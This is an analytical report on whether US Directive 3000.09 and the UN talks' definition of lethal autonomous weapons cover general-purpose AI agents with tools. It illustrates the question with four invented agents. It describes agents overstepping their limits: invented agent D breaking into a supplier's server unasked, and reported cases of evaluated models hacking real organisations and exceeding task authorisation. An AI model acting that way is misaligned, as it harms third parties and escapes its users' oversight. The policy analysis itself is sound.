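# Whether definitions of autonomous weapons cover general-purpose AI agents with tool access

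## General-purpose agents and the four examples used as tests

Most definitions describe an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. Diplomats, soldiers and lawyers have argued over the wording for more than a decade because it determines which machines the rules cover. The three most relevant versions here are the definition in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the draft text that states have been negotiating at the UN under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (a treaty on particular kinds of arms), and the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. The familiar examples are purpose-built machines such as loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find something to strike.

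Companies sell general-purpose AI agents for writing software, answering customers and searching records. But a buyer can connect the same agent to programs that break into computers, or to the controls of an armed drone, and it is unclear whether the result falls under any of the three definitions. If rules on autonomous weapons should cover such agents, lawmakers would also have to choose whether to apply them to the trained model, to the whole system that someone builds around it, or to a particular use of that system.

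### How a language-model agent works

The core of the agent is a language model, a network trained on very large amounts of text that takes in text and produces more of it. "Model" here means only this trained network, before anyone connects it to anything. It needs tools to open a file or send a message. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as a command line, a web search, a network scanner, or a drone's control interface. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the language model as supplying the reasoning and the tool interface as supplying the hands.

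An agent is a model that plans, calls tools and reads the results in a loop as it works towards a goal. Willison (2025) quotes a shorter definition from Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic: "models using tools in a loop".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a turn of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project. Codex puts this request into a longer text, the prompt, which also contains general instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and the agent's permissions: which folders it may write to, what network access it has, and when it must ask the user before running a command. The model takes in the whole prompt and returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. In this case, it returns a brief plan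 and a request to run the command that prints the README.

The software around the model, rather than the model itself, runs the command and adds the output to the prompt. The model then receives the longer prompt, which now includes the contents of the file, and returns its next request. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single instruction can set off hundreds of calls. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) calls the surrounding software the "scaffold". The scaffold also supplies the memory and the control flow that determines when the run continues or stops.

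In a general-purpose agent, the model chooses the steps as it works. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses this to distinguish agents from simpler "workflows", in which programmers fix the path in code. Two runs of the same agent on the same task may therefore take different paths, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out, and the results of early steps become part of the input to later ones. So a person who gives an agent an instruction sets the goal but knows only roughly what the agent will do. Builders can reduce this uncertainty by having the agent pause for human feedback at checkpoints or by setting limits such as a maximum number of rounds, both of which Anthropic describes. These controls are part of the software around the model, and another builder can leave them out.

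Tools can also let agents act on the physical world. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists physical robots alongside web browsers and company databases among the things that agents act on. *Agentic IoT* (2026), which deals with agents that run networks of connected devices, treats physical effects as a reason for extra caution. In its proposed design, a safety module checks every tool call against operational limits before it is carried out. On the model's side, a request to print a file differs little from a request to fly a drone to a set of coordinates. Both are a few lines of text, and the danger of the second comes from the equipment that carries it out.

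### One model in different systems

An assembled system is a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, sensors and any weapons it can command. The distinction matters in practice because different people often control the model and the assembled system. In Codex, the tool list and the permissions reach the model as separate inputs, and a user can change them without altering the model. Bolin's sample tool list contains a command line, a planning tool, a web search, and a weather forecast that the user has added. If the user replaced the weather forecast with an interface that releases a munition, the assembled system could kill someone even though the model was unchanged.

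The product's built-in restrictions would not necessarily apply to an added weapons interface. Codex confines its own command-line tool to what the permissions allow, but Bolin notes that external tools must enforce their own guardrails, so the interface would have only the limits its builder had put there.

Changing an agent's permissions is enough to make it a different system, even if its tools stay the same. A user can veto each command if the agent must ask first, but not if it has standing approval. Permissions can also change by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test environments that had live internet access by mistake. As a result, models doing hacking exercises broke into the real systems of three organisations.

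A deployment is a narrower category still, because it is the use of an assembled system by particular people for a particular purpose, place and time. A navy might use a group of armed drones commanded by an agent to guard an empty stretch of sea during an exercise, then use the same system a month later to guard a harbour full of fishing boats. The second deployment puts bystanders in more danger, even though the assembled system is identical.

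### What a legal definition does

A legal definition determines which objects trigger duties. The duties for a weapon may include tests, approval by senior officials, or a legal review, in which a state checks before fielding the weapon that its forces can use it lawfully. For some weapons, the duty is not to possess them. An object outside the definition triggers none of these duties, however dangerous it is, unless another rule covers it.

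A definition can be too narrow or too broad. If it covers only machines manufactured as weapons, an army can avoid it by assembling an equivalent system from commercial parts. If it covers any software that could contribute to an attack, every office computer with a command line needs a weapons review, and officials will soon approve systems without scrutiny or stop doing the reviews. Fixing one problem tends to cause the other, so small differences in wording matter.

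A definition can classify an object by what its makers made it for (a design test), what it can do (a capability test) or what people use it for (a use test), and the result depends heavily on which test applies. A quadcopter sold for filming weddings is not a weapon under a design test. It could count as one under a capability test because it can carry a grenade, and it is one under a use test when a soldier drops a grenade from it.

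A capability test and a use test can also give different results on whether a weapon is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. Its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full. But a 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link between operator and drone, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there. STM disputes that. The Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can carry out an entire mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. On that account, the Altius would be an autonomous weapon under a capability test but not under a use test. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends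 both on a system's technical ability to operate autonomously and on "the choice to let it do so".

The tests are even less likely to give the same answer for a general-purpose model. Its developers did not design it for a single task, it can do many things, and its use may change with the next instruction.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

According to Just Security, arguments about autonomy in weapons stayed mostly among specialists until recently. Two developments in the United States changed that. One was how quickly the military adopted commercial AI models. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out to give its three million civilian and military staff access to leading models, and to field new models within 30 days of their public release. One of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, is meant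 to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

The other was a public dispute over Claude, Anthropic's model, which the military was already using for operational planning and cyber operations. The department wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use", but Anthropic would not give up its exception for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive described these as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and leave both the choice of targets and the attack to the machine. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting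 of Anthropic* (2026).

Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that President Trump ordered the armed forces in June to adopt AI faster. The White House also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. At the start of December, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

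### Four example agents

The four agents below are invented, but each resembles something that exists or that a military has asked for. All four run on the same commercial model, so they can differ only in their tools, instructions and permissions, or in how people use them.

Agent A works for an army's cyber unit during a war between two states. Its tools are a command line with internet access, a network scanner (which finds the machines on a network and the services they run), and a store of attack programs that it can adapt. The unit's commander tells it to disable the computer network through which the enemy army sends fuel and ammunition to the front. The commander gives it one known point of entry but no list of machines. From there the agent maps the network, picks the machines to enter, and shuts them down or wipes their data. The commander starts the run and can stop it, but nobody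 approves the steps in between. The system includes no munition. Hackers have already used a commercial agent for comparable work, though for espionage. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using the company's coding agent to attempt break-ins at about thirty organisations, and assessed that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

Agent B controls six armed quadcopters. Its tools let it launch each drone, send it to a position, read its camera and release its munition. A battalion commander tells it to keep a bridge closed to the enemy until six the next morning. The instruction does not list vehicles or people to attack, and it does not strictly require an attack, since a drone hovering low over the road might turn a driver back. The agent works out from the camera images what is approaching and decides how to respond. The commander has chosen the bridge and the hours and can recall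 the drones at any time, but does not watch the cameras or approve individual strikes.

Agent C runs in a brigade headquarters and cannot fire weapons. It can read drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports, and it can enter proposed orders in the system that assigns work to artillery and drone crews. It is instructed to find enemy targets in the brigade's sector, rank them by importance and match each one with the crew best placed to hit it. An officer sees each target, its rank and the suggested crew on a screen, then approves or rejects the proposal. Only approved orders reach the crew, which then fires. The example does not specify how long the officer spends on each proposal or how much of the evidence the screen shows. Similar agents are already on offer. Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which agents turn incoming data into proposed courses of action for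 commanders, and Just Security finds it unclear where such a use would fall among the Pentagon's categories.

Agent D has no connection to any armed force. It works in the accounts department of a furniture importer, with a command line, a web browser and access to the firm's files and email. An employee asks it to find out why a supplier's last three invoices do not match the deliveries. The records that would explain this are on the supplier's password-protected server. The agent guesses the password, copies the records and finishes its report. The employee neither requested nor approved the break-in and learns of it only later. Nobody gave the agent hacking tools, and it needed only the command line. The Straits Times reported a similar finding by India's cybersecurity agency in *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). The agency said in October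 2026 that agents had "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks" and entered the live systems of Indian organisations, none of which noticed. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. In both cases AI developers were testing their models, whereas agent D breaks in during ordinary office work.

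## What US Directive 3000.09 says and whom it binds

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's internal policy on autonomy in weapons. The first version dates from November 2012. The second, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. As of early December 2026 it appears to still be in force, although the White House ordered an update in June. The department said it issued the 2023 version because the world and the department had changed over ten years, and because its own rules require it to reissue directives periodically.

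### Who has to follow it

The directive binds the Secretary of Defense's office, the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and every other body in the department. It covers a weapon's whole life, from design and testing to purchase and use in the field. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would also be a combatant command, so the directive would apply to it once it starts work. Vincent reports that the Pentagon wants it to start by October 2027.

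The CIA is not part of the department, so the directive would not require anyone to approve a CIA armed drone that chose its own targets. The same is true for police forces and foreign armies. Private companies have no duties under the directive either, but it affects those that want to sell the department an autonomous weapon, because the officials buying the weapon have to put it through the approval process. An AI developer whose model is used in that weapon also has no duties under the directive, though its contract may impose some.

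The directive is also a policy rather than a statute. The department wrote it and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive's glossary counts a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and engage targets with no "further intervention by an operator". A weapon that meets this definition is still autonomous if a person can override it. The glossary calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if operators can step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An example would be a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches and can switch it off.

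A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may on its own find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to engage. "Fire and forget" missiles, which can lock on to a target after launch, also count as semi-autonomous if the procedures for using them make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator selected.

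The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon roughly separates two recent types of drone. According to Just Security, operators picked the final targets on their screens in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and detonate by themselves. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone could already detect and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, and arguably met the definition then.

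### The terms inside the definitions

Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on whether an operator selected the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) referred throughout to a "human operator". The 2023 version dropped "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. An AI agent therefore cannot be the operator, and drones are not semi-autonomous just because an agent picked their targets. If an agent that commands drones is part of the weapon at all, it is part of the weapon's autonomy.

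The definition of target selection also changed, from the "determination" that forces should engage a target or a specific group of targets in 2012 to the "identification" of the target or group for engagement in 2023. The newer definition could be easier to meet, since software can identify something long before anyone decides to shoot at it. But the same glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets by itself, provided the operator keeps "the decision to select" them. Selection therefore still seems to mean a decision, though the wording is imprecise, especially for software that proposes targets to an officer.

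The directive added a separate entry for "specific target group" in 2023. The term means a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets or a particular type, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An officer who sends a weapon to destroy the tank column on the northern road has selected a specific target group, but one who sends it to destroy any tank of a given model has not. A weapon that can carry out the second order without further help is autonomous.

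Just Security argues that the department has not made clear how tightly bounded a group must be. The exclusion of classes and types partly answers this, since an order to hit "any armored vehicle" plainly does not select a specific group. But it does not resolve another of Just Security's examples, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still engaging the group the operator selected or are now selecting targets themselves. The glossary does not specify how long a selection lasts.

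The directive does not define its most basic term, "weapon system". Its glossary refers the reader to a separate publication, the *DoD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms*. The glossary does not define "engage" either, although its entry on unintended engagements describes them as uses of force, which suggests that any engagement is a use of force. The directive's categories thus apply to things that officials already regard as weapon systems. They give little help in deciding whether something is a weapon at all, which may be unclear for a commercial model connected to a few tools.

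The directive combines tests of capability, design and use. It defines an autonomous weapon system by capability, as one that *can* select and engage targets. A semi-autonomous one is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected, which looks more like a design test. Several exemptions from the approval process also depend on how the department means to use the weapon. Anduril's Altius drones can hunt alone, which makes them autonomous by capability, but they reportedly leave the final decision to an operator, so their intended use is semi-autonomous. Just Security treats them as semi-autonomous in practice because it reads the definition of an autonomous weapon as covering only systems "able and authorized" to select targets. The definition doesn't mention authorization, but the approval rules also look beyond capability, since they let a semi-autonomous weapon skip senior review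 if none of its modes is intended to be autonomous. A general-purpose agent connected to cameras and munitions may well be able to select and engage targets, so the intention stated in its paperwork would decide how the department treats it.

### What the directive leaves out

The first exclusion covers "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It applies regardless of the harm they can do, so an agent such as A is outside the directive even when it disables an army's supply network. The 2012 version excluded "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", which was, if anything, slightly narrower.

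This exclusion covers only one means of attack. The directive expressly applies to force that is lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic. It covers a machine that finds enemy radars and jams them with radio energy, but not a program that breaks into the same radars through a network.

The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (by laser or wire, for example), mines and unexploded ordnance. In 2012 the exclusion for unarmed platforms covered only unmanned ones, but it now covers crewed ones too. The last exclusion, new in 2023, is for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It does not change the directive's scope, which was always limited to weapon systems, but it confirms that autonomy alone does not bring a system under the directive. Agent D, which works in an accounts department, would be outside the directive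 even if the Defense Department used it. A military planning tool would also be outside unless it counted as part of a weapon system.

### The approval process

Most autonomous weapon systems need approval from senior officials twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Officials first have to establish whether the weapon needs this review at all. There are four exemptions:

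1. Semi-autonomous weapon systems, if no mode of operation is intended to be autonomous.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. They may engage only materiel, which roughly means equipment as opposed to people.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.
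4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, in line with the department's separate policy on non-lethal weapons.

The 2012 directive did not include the third exemption. Its second exemption was narrower because it did not mention networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from the base or ship it protects.

The fourth exemption covers only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets. The Department of Defense gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example in 2012, but the current text has no example. An autonomous jammer that qualifies skips the senior review but remains subject to the directive, so it still needs realistic testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment.

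The department's acquisition guidance must require officials to record any decision that a weapon is exempt from review. The directive recommends that they do this before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a particular weapon needs review.

If it does, three people must approve it before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design will let commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for more input. They also look at the risk to people and things that are not targets, the plans for testing,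 and a preliminary legal review.

The second review comes before fielding, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official as a reviewer. The plans from the first review must by then have produced results. The reviewers want tests under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, controls that a trained operator can readily understand, proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves, and a completed legal review. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could make it fail.

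A new version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This requirement could matter a great deal for weapons built on commercial models, because the department aims to field new models within 30 days of their release. Replacing one language model with another changes the algorithms, but the directive does not specify how different the new model must be to require new reviews.

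An autonomous weapon system made by modifying an ordinary weapon also needs senior review unless an exemption applies. Combatant commanders must separately ensure that their forces do not modify or use weapons in ways that fall outside the exemptions without specific approval. So a battalion that connected an agent to its armed quadcopters, as in example B, could not avoid the rule on the grounds that it had bought no autonomous weapon. It might miss the first review, because outside major programmes formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, which an improvised project may never have. But the second review would still apply if the assembled system is an autonomous weapon system, because "fielding" means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use, however it was obtained.

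A general-purpose agent might have trouble meeting one condition for approval, which is that the AI in a weapon must comply with the department's ethical principles. One of these principles requires AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and testers to assess their safety within those uses. An agent that can take on any task its operator types in lacks the fairly clear use that a loitering munition has, unless the people who assemble the system first narrow what it can do.

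In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The 2012 version allowed this too, but it stated that a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version omits that limit. The omission is probably less significant than it looks, because the waiver applies to the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, while another part of the directive separately requires the armed services to make sure that legal reviews take place. A provision drafted in the U.S. Congress would require the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and to give its rationale, the weapon it covers and its expected duration.

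### Human judgment, and no ban

The directive's central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's setting. For example, a gun that has seconds to stop a missile over open water may need less human judgment, and leaves less time for it, than a drone circling above a town.

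A commander could meet the directive's requirement for human judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon and what it may attack, having learned from tests how it tends to behave. The requirement does not extend to control, so it does not mean that a person must approve each strike, watch the weapon as it works or be able to call it back. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

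The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though journalists and campaigners sometimes describe it that way. Michael Horowitz, who then headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The department may even field autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but senior officials must first review and approve them, because the directive's exemptions for autonomous weapons are all limited to use against materiel.

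Outsiders cannot easily tell how often that happens. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular system. Just Security thinks the directive is most naturally read to mean that the military does not currently authorise offensive weapons of this kind, and it knows of no report that the military has deployed one. The absence of known reports is useful evidence, but that reading goes further than the text supports, because the directive sets out how to authorise such a weapon and does not indicate whether anyone has done so.

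### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. It justifies the yearly review by the speed at which AI capabilities are changing. Just over ten years passed between the directive's first version and its second.

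The update must make the military's adoption of AI "deliberate", keep the systems under the chain of command and fit the administration's wider policy on AI in national security. Parts of that policy favour fast adoption. Agencies should remove unnecessary barriers to deployment, make the most advanced models broadly available and adapt commercial or open-source AI. Other parts call for AI that is reliable and controllable, and for commanders to remain accountable for how their forces use it. The memorandum does not call for a new definition or mention any category of weapon, so an update could meet all these requirements whether it left the 2023 glossary unchanged or rewrote it completely. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never become public.

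The 90 days ran out on 3 September. In late July Just Security still described the update as pending, and Vincent's account of the memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command, published on 2 December, contains nothing about a new directive. The department may have finished an update without publishing it, or published it with little notice. But no replacement text appears to be public, so the 2023 definitions are the ones to apply to the four example agents.

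A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might provoke such incidents so that host countries would close their bases to US forces. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, what would protect civilians in host countries, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. None of the questions was about the definition, but two covered "AI-enabled decision support systems" as well as weapons. These systems advise commanders and do not fire weapons, so the directive may not cover them.

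### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in 2026, and the most clearly worded ones mostly build on the directive's definition. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* copies it almost word for word. Two other bills also use the Pentagon's vocabulary. Senator Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (2026) would set requirements for human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapon systems, and Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* contains design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, from March, addresses limits on the department's use of AI more generally.

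The proposal that got furthest in the Senate is part of the annual defence authorisation bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, and that the draft would write the directive's review process into law. If it passed, the Pentagon could no longer abolish the reviews by itself. The committee also specified some of what human judgment requires. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would essentially ban the use of AI or autonomy to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That would turn a design requirement into a prohibition,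 but the prohibition would depend on a phrase the department has deliberately left open. Liang also describes the draft as largely supportive of the Pentagon's plans for AI agents.

Much of the committee's text came from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) describes two tiers of risk for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, and a requirement that operators be able to monitor and switch off "any deployed AI-enabled system". That requirement could also apply to an agent that is not a weapon.

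Two House proposals would also go beyond the directive's categories. Representatives Tom Barrett, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs introduced H.R. 9729 on 17 July. The bill covers AI-enabled weapons as well as autonomous ones, and any strike meant to kill would need either meaningful human oversight or a person in the loop who makes the decision (Office of Congressman Tom Barrett, *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight*, 2026). For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). Missile defence would be exempt. The target check would affect an agent like C even though a crew does the firing.

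The other proposal is a clause in the House version of the defence bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". This describes agent C quite closely. The clause would put such an agent under separate guidelines, as strict as the Pentagon chose to make them, but would not make it an autonomous weapon system.

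None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a motion to take up the Senate's defence bill failed on 14 July. It received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists debate on the House floor but no final text agreed by both chambers.

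## What states agreed in the UN talks on conventional weapons

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Department of Defense. The closest thing to an international definition is the description of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) that states agreed on in Geneva on 4 September 2026. The description has no legal force, but a treaty would probably start from it, and its wording differs from the directive's in ways that matter for general-purpose agents.

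### How the talks work

The 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular kinds of weapon through protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus (Le Poidevin, 2026). Since 2017 they have discussed autonomous weapons through a Group of Governmental Experts (the GGE on LAWS). In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so it could draft rules without deciding whether they would be legally binding. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a single draft, called the rolling text, as the talks went on.

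Under consensus, one state can block a phrase that all the others accept, so delegates often settle on wording that opposing camps can interpret differently. In a machine-generated United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate on 31 August, Norway's delegate described part of the definition as "constructive ambiguity". If no wording is acceptable to every state, the passage is removed. In another United Nations (2026) transcript, from 3 September, den Bosch explained why he had deleted a paragraph against states making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law of war). He said some states could not accept "shall", which implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties.

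### The December 2025 draft, phrase by phrase

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" that includes at least one weapon as well as technological components. The combination must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes "in the execution of these tasks". Three subparagraphs cover human-set targets, non-lethal use and future changes to the wording.

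The word "combination" means that a LAWS need not be a single machine, but states disagreed about how closely its parts had to fit together. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reads "functionally integrated" as a fairly strict test, under which a component belongs to the system only if the weapon needs it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, is not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. Israel's delegation read the phrase almost the opposite way. It feared that "functionally" would cover outside components that only supply information, and asked for "integral" components instead. Russia wanted to keep the phrase, or an equivalent, so that the definition would cover systems whose weapons, sensors and command functions are in separate units. On Russia's reading, a language model in a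 distant data centre could be part of a weapon whose drones are at the front.

The system must also be able to do all three of the following: identify, select and attack targets. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore were among those who wanted all three verbs, because they thought a definition without "identify" might cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could exclude some weapons. Norway later called its acceptance of the longer list a big concession.

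South Africa wanted the definition to cover only systems that can "positively identify" a target, hoping this would make identification more certain and help with accountability. Norway agreed that any such weapon should have this ability but objected to putting it in the definition, since that would exclude the systems that are worst at telling targets apart. The adopted text does not contain the word "positively".

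The phrase about a human operator refers to intervention while the system identifies, selects and engages a target. A person who wrote the software, launched the drone or set the hours of its mission has not intervened in those tasks. The operator also has to be human, so supervision by a software agent does not take a drone outside the definition. The Pentagon's directive has the same effect. In December, the chair's team had just replaced "user" with "operator" and restored "identify" to the list of tasks, according to Acheson (2026), *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

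Under subparagraph A of the draft, the fact that a person set a system's target parameters does not by itself exclude the system from the definition. Without this provision, an officer could tell a drone to attack any vehicle with a certain outline and then claim to have chosen the target. The officer has supplied a target profile, a general description that triggers an attack on whatever matches it, but the drone still selects which vehicle to hit.

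Subparagraph B deals with the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, noting that it appears in the group's mandate. Bruun and colleagues report that most states wanted to delete it, because whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it, and because the word might exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects. The draft contains a compromise, based on a suggestion from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that keeps the word but specifies that a LAWS still counts as one when someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects.

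The opening words, "Within the scope of the application of the CCW", were in square brackets, which mark text that diplomats have not agreed. The convention deals with armed conflict, so with those words included, the description would not cover a police drone that attacked a suspect, or an office agent such as D. At the UN General Assembly's informal consultations in New York in May 2025, many states welcomed the chance to discuss uses outside armed conflict, including law enforcement. But in Geneva, delegates were still reading out the limit as part of the paragraph on 31 August.

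### When a person has already chosen the target

*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) describes the March 2026 session at which states debated the December draft. By June, the draft had a new exclusion for systems where "the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target or group of targets. The draft also kept and expanded the older rule about parameters. Under that rule, a system still falls within the definition if people have only set, through its design, programming or other means, which potential targets or target characteristics it should look for.

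These two rules are in tension, and much of the debate on 31 August was about the boundary between them. Pakistan's delegate pointed out that armed forces usually define a group of targets by its characteristics. If "all vehicles of this type in this valley" counts as a specific group, the exclusion cancels the rule about parameters, and the definition covers very little. It would even miss what Pakistan called the paradigm case, a munition that is sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period and selects its own engagements.

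The ICRC shared this worry and suggested changing "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets", so that an order to attack tanks in general would clearly not qualify. Brazil, Switzerland, Norway and Austria also preferred the ICRC's wording, but Russia would not accept it. In den Bosch had chosen his own wording because he thought the ICRC's version would treat every member of the group as an individual target and make the word "group" redundant.

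Brazil raised a separate problem about time. States had written the exclusion for "fire and forget" missiles, which fly briefly towards a target known to the operator. But a loitering munition can also receive a specific target and then search for it for hours or even days, by which time civilians may have moved in. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland supported the proposal, and Norway and Peru were interested in it.

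Norway would have preferred no exclusion. It argued that a definition imposes no duties and only sets out what the rules will cover, so including close-in guns and other existing weapons that hardly anyone objects to does little harm. Negotiators can narrow a broad definition later, but would find it much harder to widen a narrow one. India and China were more worried that the definition would be too broad. India's delegate noted that the "technological components" in the definition are not themselves weapons and mostly have peaceful uses, and wanted the text to protect civilian research.

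### The text adopted on 4 September

The group adopted its report by consensus on the last day of its mandate. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). Paragraph 25, as quoted by EJIL: Talk!, keeps the structure of the December draft but changes most of the main phrases.

| Part of the description | Draft of December 2025 | Paragraph 25 as adopted |
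|---|---|---|
| What the system consists of | a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" |
| What it can do | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| The effect on people | not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
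| Whose intervention is missing | "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "a human being operating the system" |

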